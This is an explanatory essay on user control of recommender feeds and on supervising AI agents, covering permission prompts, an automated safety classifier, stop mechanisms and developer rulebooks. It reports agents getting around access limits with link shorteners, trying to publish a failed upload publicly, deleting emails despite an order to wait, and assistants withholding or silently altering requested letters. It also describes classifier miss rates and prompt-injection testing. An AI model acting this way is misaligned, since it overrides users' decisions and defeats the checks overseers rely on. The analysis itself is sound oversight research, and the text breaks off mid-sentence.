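Some platforms do collect statements from users, but these may have little effect if the recommender just adds them to the behavioural data. Suppose an app keeps a score for each topic. A full viewing adds 1, a skip subtracts 1, pressing "not interested" subtracts 5, and choosing the topic as an interest adds 5.

A video app scores each topic by adding 1 point for every video a user watches and subtracting 1 for every video she skips. Anything she tells the app directly counts for 5 points, for or against. One user wants to stop seeing diet videos and see more pottery. In one week the app shows her 40 diet videos. She watches 30, mostly late at night, skips 8 and presses "not interested" on 2, so dieting scores 30 − 8 − 10 = 12. She has chosen pottery as an interest, and she watches 4 of 6 pottery videos and skips 2, so pottery scores 5 + 4 − 2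 = 7. The app keeps favouring diet videos because her 30 viewings outweigh her three statements.

The designer could make "not interested" subtract 8. Dieting would then score 6, just below pottery, but would move ahead again as soon as she watched two more diet videos. A heavier weight would also make an accidental press more harmful.

A better solution is to store "no diet videos" separately and remove those videos before ranking the rest. Her instruction would then apply no matter how many diet videos she watched elsewhere or by accident. The off-switch game raised the same choice between treating a user's answer as evidence and treating it as final. The app must still decide which videos are about dieting, and it will sometimes hide a harmless recipe or let through a diet video with an innocent title, but she would have a much better idea of what to expect.

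### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random and asked each person questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

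The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers were spread.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
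| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, people's behaviour favoured the algorithm even though they said they preferred the chronological list. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for tweets in general, so the results don't support replacing every inferred feed with a chronological one. The results do suggest that engagement is a poor guide to which political posts people want.

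The researchers also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and made people happier. But it did this mostly by leaving out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want could therefore narrow what they see, although a platform with millions of tweets might find more civil ones from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single moment, so it can't show how either feed would change people over time.

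### Audits of feedback buttons

The best-known audit of buttons for correcting a recommender is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation. It drew on data from 22,722 volunteers and almost 568 million videos. Engadget reported that the "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" about 11 per cent. Even the most effective button failed to prevent more than half of them, perhaps partly because blocking one channel can't stop similar videos from others.

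Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3 per cent felt the controls made no difference to their recommendations. The two more effective buttons did make a difference, but the others made little.

Kaplan and colleagues' audit of TikTok found stronger effects. They ran the app on simulated phones and trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they could compare different behaviour from the same starting point. In the first test, on cooking, two accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16 per cent for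 those that skipped and 4.75 per cent for those that used "Not Interested". That 4.75 per cent did not differ significantly from the share for an account with no known interests.

On TikTok, then, a stated preference can outweigh a full viewing, unlike in the diet example. Stating it also took little effort, since each account pressed the button on only about ten of 200 videos (4.75 per cent). But users first have to find the button, which is in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video. In 15 further runs across the three topics, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and did not differ significantly from it in the other five.

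The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again while otherwise identical accounts continued to reject it. They counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the others.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
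| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't always a fault. These accounts watched every video they received on the topic, and a person who did that with cooking videos might well have changed her mind. But someone trying to give up gambling might also watch every gambling video she receives in a weak moment, and viewing history alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The YouTube and TikTok figures aren't directly comparable. Mozilla studied real people with many interests, while the TikTok accounts were programs that consistently rejected one topic. Part of the fall from 30.5 to 4.75 per cent came from no longer rewarding the topic. Compared with skipping, the button cut cooking videos by about 70 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that ordinary users would see the same effects. Results like these may also not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025)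 found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly.

### Controls that only feel effective

Users may believe a control works when it does nothing. For *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built a feed with settings whose effects were hard to check, then studied through interviews and an online experiment how people used it. One setting was a slider for the popularity of the posts. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting had only shuffled the posts.

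The Mozilla survey seems to show the opposite, since many people dismissed buttons that had some effect. This is probably because some failures are easier to notice. Someone who blocks a subject and sees it again the next day knows that something went wrong, but after moving a slider towards "less popular", they can't tell what the feed would have looked like otherwise.

A platform that judges a new control by user satisfaction could therefore keep a useless one. To test a control, the platform can give some users a version that does nothing, like a placebo in a drug trial, and compare what appears in the two groups' feeds. Comparing the groups' satisfaction would show how much of it doesn't depend on the control working. Such a test deceives some users, so it should be short and exclude topics that could harm them, such as self-harm or gambling.

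Changing how a feed moves can also affect how in control people feel. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested two changes to TikTok's design. When autoplay was off and people had to start each video themselves, they felt significantly more in control and their sense of time was less distorted. Splitting the feed into pages had subtler effects, but participants liked it best. The autoplay result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because a pause before each video gives a user's reflective side a chance to stop. Turning off autoplay might also give the recommender better data, since a deliberate tap is stronger evidence of interest than not swiping away. But it doesn't help users change what the recommender has already inferred.

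### Editable interests, plain-language requests and resets

In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which shows users the topics its AI has inferred from their activity. Net Influencer's *Instagram Launches 'Your Algorithm' Tool For Reels Content Customization* quotes Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, as saying that users can remove topics the AI got wrong. They can also add topics and say what they want to see less of. The tool began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, and EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* reports that it now also covers the Explore page and the main feed. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that users still can't ask for fewer advertisements.

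Pressing "not interested" on a diet video doesn't indicate whether the user objects to the subject, the presenter or the music. Removing "dieting" from a list like this is much clearer, and the user can see what the app had inferred. But the list is only a summary, and the ranking model may use thousands of signals that don't correspond to any named topic. Removing a topic from the list may leave most of those signals in place. Dataconomy's *Instagram launches Your Algorithm for Reels* (2025) reports that Instagram described the tool at its launch as being at an early stage, and there is little public evidence so far on how much it changes a feed. An audit could test this with two copied accounts by removing a topic from one account's list, leaving it on the other's, and comparing their feeds.

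Instagram also plans to let users describe the "moods, vibes, or content types" they want. Meta has been developing a similar feature for its text-based network, Threads, where users could say what they want to see more or less of. Plain language lets people express wishes that no menu covers, such as "cooking, but nothing about losing weight". But the system still has to infer what the words mean, as it does with the request to tidy an inbox. Users could correct misunderstandings more easily if the app first showed them its interpretation, with a few examples of what it would add and remove.

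TikTok lets users refresh their For You feed or block videos by keyword. Users can refresh the feed without knowing what went wrong, but this discards good inferences along with bad ones. It also doesn't change their habits, and TikTok's own advice, quoted by Kaplan and colleagues, is that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". If a user goes back to watching diet videos at midnight, the new feed will probably come to resemble the old one. Keyword blocks work more like rules, so later viewing shouldn't weaken them, but they miss any video that avoids the word.

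Users can also choose a different feed. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets them pick from feeds that other people have built, and some large platforms offer a chronological list. A chronological feed of followed accounts is easy to predict because anyone can understand the rule. Users change what it contains by following or unfollowing accounts.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these choices compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time through a control that is directly and easily accessible. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things like interests or behaviour.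 According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can designate a service as one of the largest if a tenth of the EU's population visits it each month. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list.

The most detailed ruling on these articles came from a private lawsuit in the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to reach. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that, by the court's reasoning, people who move between sections have not decided to return to the profiled feed, and making them choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue".

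The court had objected to another bad inference. Meta's design in effect treated opening the app as withdrawing an explicit choice. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, but it made them on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until mid-March. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). It kept the penalty at €100,000 for each day of non-compliance and doubled the maximum to €10 million. Meta no longer disputed the breach in that appeal, but said it would do so in separate proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

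Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that sued, complained that Meta removed useful functions when people chose the feed without profiling. The appeal court did not consider this complaint because the group had not attached a claim to it. Under the order, a platform could therefore make the choice permanent and easy to find, yet discourage people from using it by making the feed without profiling worse.

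Fabbri notes that the Commission had not officially interpreted Article 27(3), which covers the choice between options, and had done little to enforce users' control over recommenders. In February 2026, however, it opened proceedings against the online shop Shein. According to Digital Watch's *Shein faces formal proceedings under EU Digital Services Act*, the Commission will check whether Shein discloses its recommenders' main parameters and offers an option without profiling.

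Most of the Commission's other recent action concerns the risks that recommenders create. In February it took the preliminary view that TikTok should change its basic design, including its recommender, and in July it asked for less personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. In November it issued a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes" on TikTok, described in its press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The finding concerns people who repeatedly watch videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", which is much the same mistake as the party host's.

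TikTok called the European Commission's preliminary findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) says this was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and that none had yet had far-reaching consequences.

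Articles 27 and 38 let users opt out of profiling but don't give them a right to correct a particular inference. Someone who likes most of her feed and wants only the diet videos gone must accept all the profiling or none of it, unless the platform chooses to offer finer controls.

### The case for relying on inference

Platforms can reply that few people want to manage a feed. Social Media Today predicts that most people won't use Instagram's new controls even though they say they want more control, as happened with privacy and security settings. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe users' stated preferences, which is one reason most still rank by engagement. Someone who never opens the settings still needs a feed, and in the Twitter study the inferred feed suited people slightly better than a chronological one. An inferred feed can also introduce people to things they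 would never have thought to ask for.

This is a good argument for making an inferred feed the default, but a weaker one against better controls. People have little reason to use a button that is hard to find, resets itself or barely works, so low use doesn't show that they are happy with what they get. Meta could test the effect of better controls by comparing how many people choose the feed without profiling in the Netherlands, where the Dutch ruling now makes that choice last, with how many do in Belgium, where the ruling doesn't apply. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often people use these controls.

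Even if few people use a control, their answers can help the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine its behavioural data with a small amount of other information to learn which kinds of content people consume without valuing. Suppose a million people watch diet videos in a day and the app asks one in a thousand whether they want more. If they all reply, the 1,000 answers are enough to estimate the share who say yes to within about three percentage points. If most say no, the app can give less weight to the time people spend on such videos. This would improve the default for people who never change a setting, though it wouldn't show what any one of them wants.

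When a user corrects a recommender, the platform has to decide how long the correction should last. If later clicks can reverse it without her noticing, she can't rely on it, but a permanent block would be a nuisance if her interests changed. The platform should choose based on how much harm a mistake would do. If she rejected cooking videos and starts watching them again, the platform can go back to recommending them, because a wrong inference would do her little harm. If she rejected betting videos, it should keep the block however many she watches, and lift it only when she asks.

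## Supervising AI agents by approval, interruption and rules

An AI agent that misreads its user can do more damage than a recommender that shows her a video she doesn't want. It can delete files, send messages or spend money, so most agents come with some means of supervision. The user can approve each action in advance, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, or let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. In some products, a second AI model can also check actions in her place.

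An AI agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. A permission prompt pauses this loop between the proposal and the action.

### Approving each action

Permission prompts require the user's consent before an agent acts, which makes them look like the safest option, but people approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

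Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6 per cent). Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

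| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but here the two seem to have missed many of the same commands. Testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot.

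Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, but they fit what developers call approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts because there are so many. Horvitz's rule for when to ask counts the burden of each question separately, but with approval fatigue, each prompt also makes the answers to later prompts less reliable.

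The study has weaknesses. Anthropic makes the check and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers whose own databases were at risk would probably have looked harder. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison counts only missed dangers, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the gap between the check and the testers is very large. Even if developers working on their own projects were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch only about 41 per cent of the dangerous commands.

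Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, so for them the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

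### Approving a plan

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests.

A plan is easier to judge than a command. It comes before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little. It describes the task in ordinary language, whereas a command may be a line of code whose effect depends on which folder the agent is in. There are also far fewer plans than commands, so a user can give each one more attention.

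The 39 per cent figure doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous plan. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design or want it to cover more, and the study planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts. A plan also leaves out many details that matter later. "Remove unused files" may be a reasonable step, but the user can't tell from the plan that the agent will count her only copy of a contract as unused. Approving a plan is therefore a good way to correct a misunderstanding of the task, but it does less to stop a harmful action within a sensible task.

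### Letting an automated check decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read and search files without a check. The agent can also edit files in the project folder unchecked, because the user can review and undo those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow each one.

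The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. However, if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

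The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would serve her goal. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. Under the classifier's instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't authorise a fix.

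The classifier that checks the agent's actions also has to infer what the user wants, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

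A stricter check would miss fewer dangerous actions but interrupt harmless work more often. The classifier's first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught, raising the miss rate on the 52 cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

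Wrongly blocking an action does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and hands over to the user. If there is no user to ask, the program ends.

The check could also make human review more useful by giving people less to read. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. At the error rates above, the check would flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would find one in six dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. People would probably read these prompts more carefully, though nobody seems to have tested this.

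Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

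Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three new Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent had succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so little of this resistance can be due to the check.

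On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Enterprise customers had more time to decide. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when a mistake could damage important live systems.

That advice is sensible, but it requires vigilance at a task the study found people do poorly. Someone who reviews a change to a live system should probably do it in a short session with few prompts, not after dozens of other approvals. Fixed rules also help, because the user can predict them. For example, auto mode never approves sending code or passwords to an outside service, so the user has to switch to another mode or run the command herself.

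### Interrupting a running agent

People who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

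Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the shift may just be users changing the settings to suit themselves. Users who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the agent from the start.

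People seem to interrupt agents mostly to get better work from them. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17 per cent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 per cent because they had changed what they wanted. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous command.

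Interruption works best when a task goes wrong slowly. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who checks after three minutes can prevent most of the wasted work. If it deletes a folder in half a second, the user can only find out afterwards. Longer tasks are also harder to supervise this way because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

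The agent can also interrupt itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 per cent were to ask about a vague or incomplete request, and only 11 per cent were to seek approval before an action. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

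Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so they can let an agent try something and then undo it. Someone who lets an agent act freely in her email has less protection.

### Why a stop must not depend on the agent reading it

Supervision failed when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails. She had told it to wait for her to approve its plan, but that instruction existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the software could drop it when condensing the history.

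She also had to give her orders to stop through the conversation. In the screenshot Willison described, the first was "Do not do that". The agent was running commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. One command included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

A typed message can fail to stop an agent in several ways. The harness may hold it until the model finishes its current step. The model may then treat it as an objection to one command ("Do not do *that*") and try another, or give the original task more weight and carry on. The software may also drop the message from the history, as it dropped the first instruction. Even if the model interprets the message correctly and stops issuing commands, it may have already started a program that deletes messages in a loop, and that program will keep running unless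 something ends it.

A reliable stop therefore has to work whether or not the model understands it. The harness can block all further actions as soon as the user presses a button. The user can also end the agent's programs through the operating system, as Yue did when she reached her computer. Or the user can withdraw the agent's access to the account through the email service, which can be done from any device and works even if the computer running the agent has frozen.

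These stops have different effects. If the harness refuses further actions but a deletion program is already running, the deletions continue. Killing all the programs ends the deletions but may leave a task half finished. Withdrawing access protects the mailbox but not the files on the computer. A good stop button would do all three. The phone app should have one too, since people often leave an agent running so they can do something else.

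The same reasoning applies to Yue's original instruction. If "don't delete without approval" had been a setting in the harness, condensing the conversation could not have removed it. Even if the agent had lost the instruction to wait, its first attempt to delete something would have produced a permission prompt. Yue would have noticed the misunderstanding after only a few prompts.

### Developers' written rules

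Developers also try to make models behave well without outside controls by writing down how a model should interpret requests and respond to being stopped. The best-known such documents are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec. Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should consider what the person immediately wants, the goal behind it, and the unstated standards she would expect a response to meet. If she asks for help with the flow of an essay, for example, she probably doesn't want a different argument. If she asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out others but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also tells Claude to respect her right to decide matters within her own life and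 work, so Claude can object to her approach but should then generally follow it.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should also look past the literal wording of instructions to the intent behind them, subject to an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come before a developer's instructions, which come before a user's. The September 2025 revision added rules for agents. An agent should work within a scope the user has agreed to, including which side goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must check with the user.

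The documents agree that a model must not resist being stopped. Under the constitution, Claude can disagree with an order to stop through legitimate means but must not undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. For a similar reason, Carey wants a stop that works regardless of the system's calculations. The Model Spec says that a model must not have avoiding shutdown as a goal, and that an agent's scope should include a time limit after which it stops unless someone renews it. The time limit stops an agent when nobody is paying attention and so nobody gives the order, a case the other rules don't cover.

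Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models puts the most weight on human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide models from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

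A user can learn something from these documents about how a model is supposed to behave, which helps her predict it, but broad rules leave a lot open. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether "neither too literally nor too liberally" allows a model to unsubscribe from newsletters when asked to tidy an inbox. The rules on stopping are much more definite, and it is easier to test whether a model follows them.

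A model follows even a definite rule only as far as its training has made it do so. The rule "stop when told" has the same weakness as Yue's messages, because the model has to receive the order, recognise it and act on it. So these rules can reduce the need for an emergency stop, but they can't replace one.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of models doing things they should not have done on real websites and servers. In two of the report's four categories, Claude got around a restriction. Sometimes it reached data that a website offered only to people with an access token or a paid account, and in other cases it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. The other two categories were running commands on a server through a basic software flaw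 and submitting a sensitive form.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects and considered them much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests it had reported earlier in the year. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and the company notified each one. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

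These cases occurred despite written rules against this behaviour. The constitution warns Claude against persuading itself that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says it is much better to report that a task can't be done as specified than to subvert a safeguard.

Supervising agents is difficult partly because an agent has to infer why it was blocked. When a web page fails to load, trying another route is helpful if the server is busy, but overrides the owner's decision if the page is meant only for paying customers. The agent may see just an error message in either case. In a similar incident inside Anthropic, which auto mode prevented, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user wanted the report uploaded, but surely didn't want it made public.

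Designers can reduce this confusion by making refusals explicit, so that an agent receives "the owner does not allow this" instead of a general failure. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of trying to get round the block. This works only if the model follows the instruction, so the limit of three blocks in a row is still useful.

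Restricting one tool is a weak limit if the agent can reach the same result another way. Blocking a web address in the fetch tool does little if a shortened link leads to the same page. A designer who wants a hard limit should enforce it at a point every route must pass through, such as the network connection. Anthropic's decision to remove live web access is an extreme version of this. Removing access makes the tests less realistic, but the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement about which websites it may use.

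### Letting users change direction

The longer an assistant works with someone, the more it can infer about her, and the more these inferences can get in the way when she changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a new instruction conflicts with what an assistant has learned from the conversation so far.

Yang first tested six AI models. In one scenario, each model spent ten rounds talking to a simulated executive about an employee named Alex, whom the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the conversation, such as an offer to bring Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the document in all 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote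 all 130 documents, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance.

Some models wrote the document but changed its meaning. In a second scenario, a founder talked through the risks of listing a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided that email. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. Newer models may behave differently. Also, the user in the first scenario gave no reason for the change, though most people probably would.

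Yang then tested how such responses affect people. In an online experiment, 360 adults in the United States managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter recommending it. When the main investor withdrew $6,000, all participants chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

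| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, quoting the user's earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without quoting it | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
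| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

In the last group, three-quarters of the participants sent a letter that kept the investment pending, although they had asked to cancel it. They could read the whole letter in the chat, and they could ask for changes or decide not to send it. Their ratings of how likely the assistant was to question their decision or try to change their mind were no higher than those of people whose assistant had obeyed. Participants whose assistant resisted openly knew that it disagreed, and every letter they sent was the one they had asked for.

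The 75 per cent figure probably overstates how many people acted against their own wishes. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and only 11 still wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and agreed with it, while others may have adjusted their opinion to match what they had sent. Even when the assistant wrote the cancellation without comment, 43 per cent of participants changed their minds and preferred suspension. The money was also imaginary, so people may have read less carefully than they would have with their own.

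Still, approval gave these users little protection, just as it gave the testers little protection from dangerous commands. They had to notice unaided that what was on the screen differed from what they had asked for. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any such difference outside the document and ask for explicit approval. A line above the letter could read, "You asked to cancel. This letter suspends the investment instead." The user could then decide without comparing the letter with her instruction.

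An assistant can also ask for permission too often. When an assistant offered an opinion and waited for permission, the share of people who sent a letter fell about as much as when it openly resisted. A pause may help someone about to withdraw her savings in a panic, but it would only be a nuisance before a routine email.

Yang's results and the OpenClaw case show opposite failures of memory. OpenClaw lost an instruction it should have kept, while Yang's models retained conclusions they should have dropped. Making an assistant remember more, or less, will fix one problem and worsen the other. It needs to keep the user's instructions separate from what it has inferred about her. In one report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant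 refused because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had set that rule deliberately, but if the assistant had only inferred from past conversations that the programmer liked to learn, it should have written the code.

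## Judging when unpredictable behaviour is acceptable

A pilot needs to know what an aircraft will do when she pulls the stick back, but a listener doesn't need to know which song a playlist will play next. A designer can use five questions to decide how much unpredictability to accept, though they are a working checklist rather than an established standard.

1. How bad is a wrong action?
2. Can the user reverse it?
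3. Will she notice it and stop it in time?
4. Who bears the harm, and did they agree to the risk?
5. Does the unpredictable method give more accurate or more valuable results than a simpler rule would?

### Estimating the expected loss

The designer can put the size of the harm, the chance of reversing it and the time needed to stop it into one estimate:

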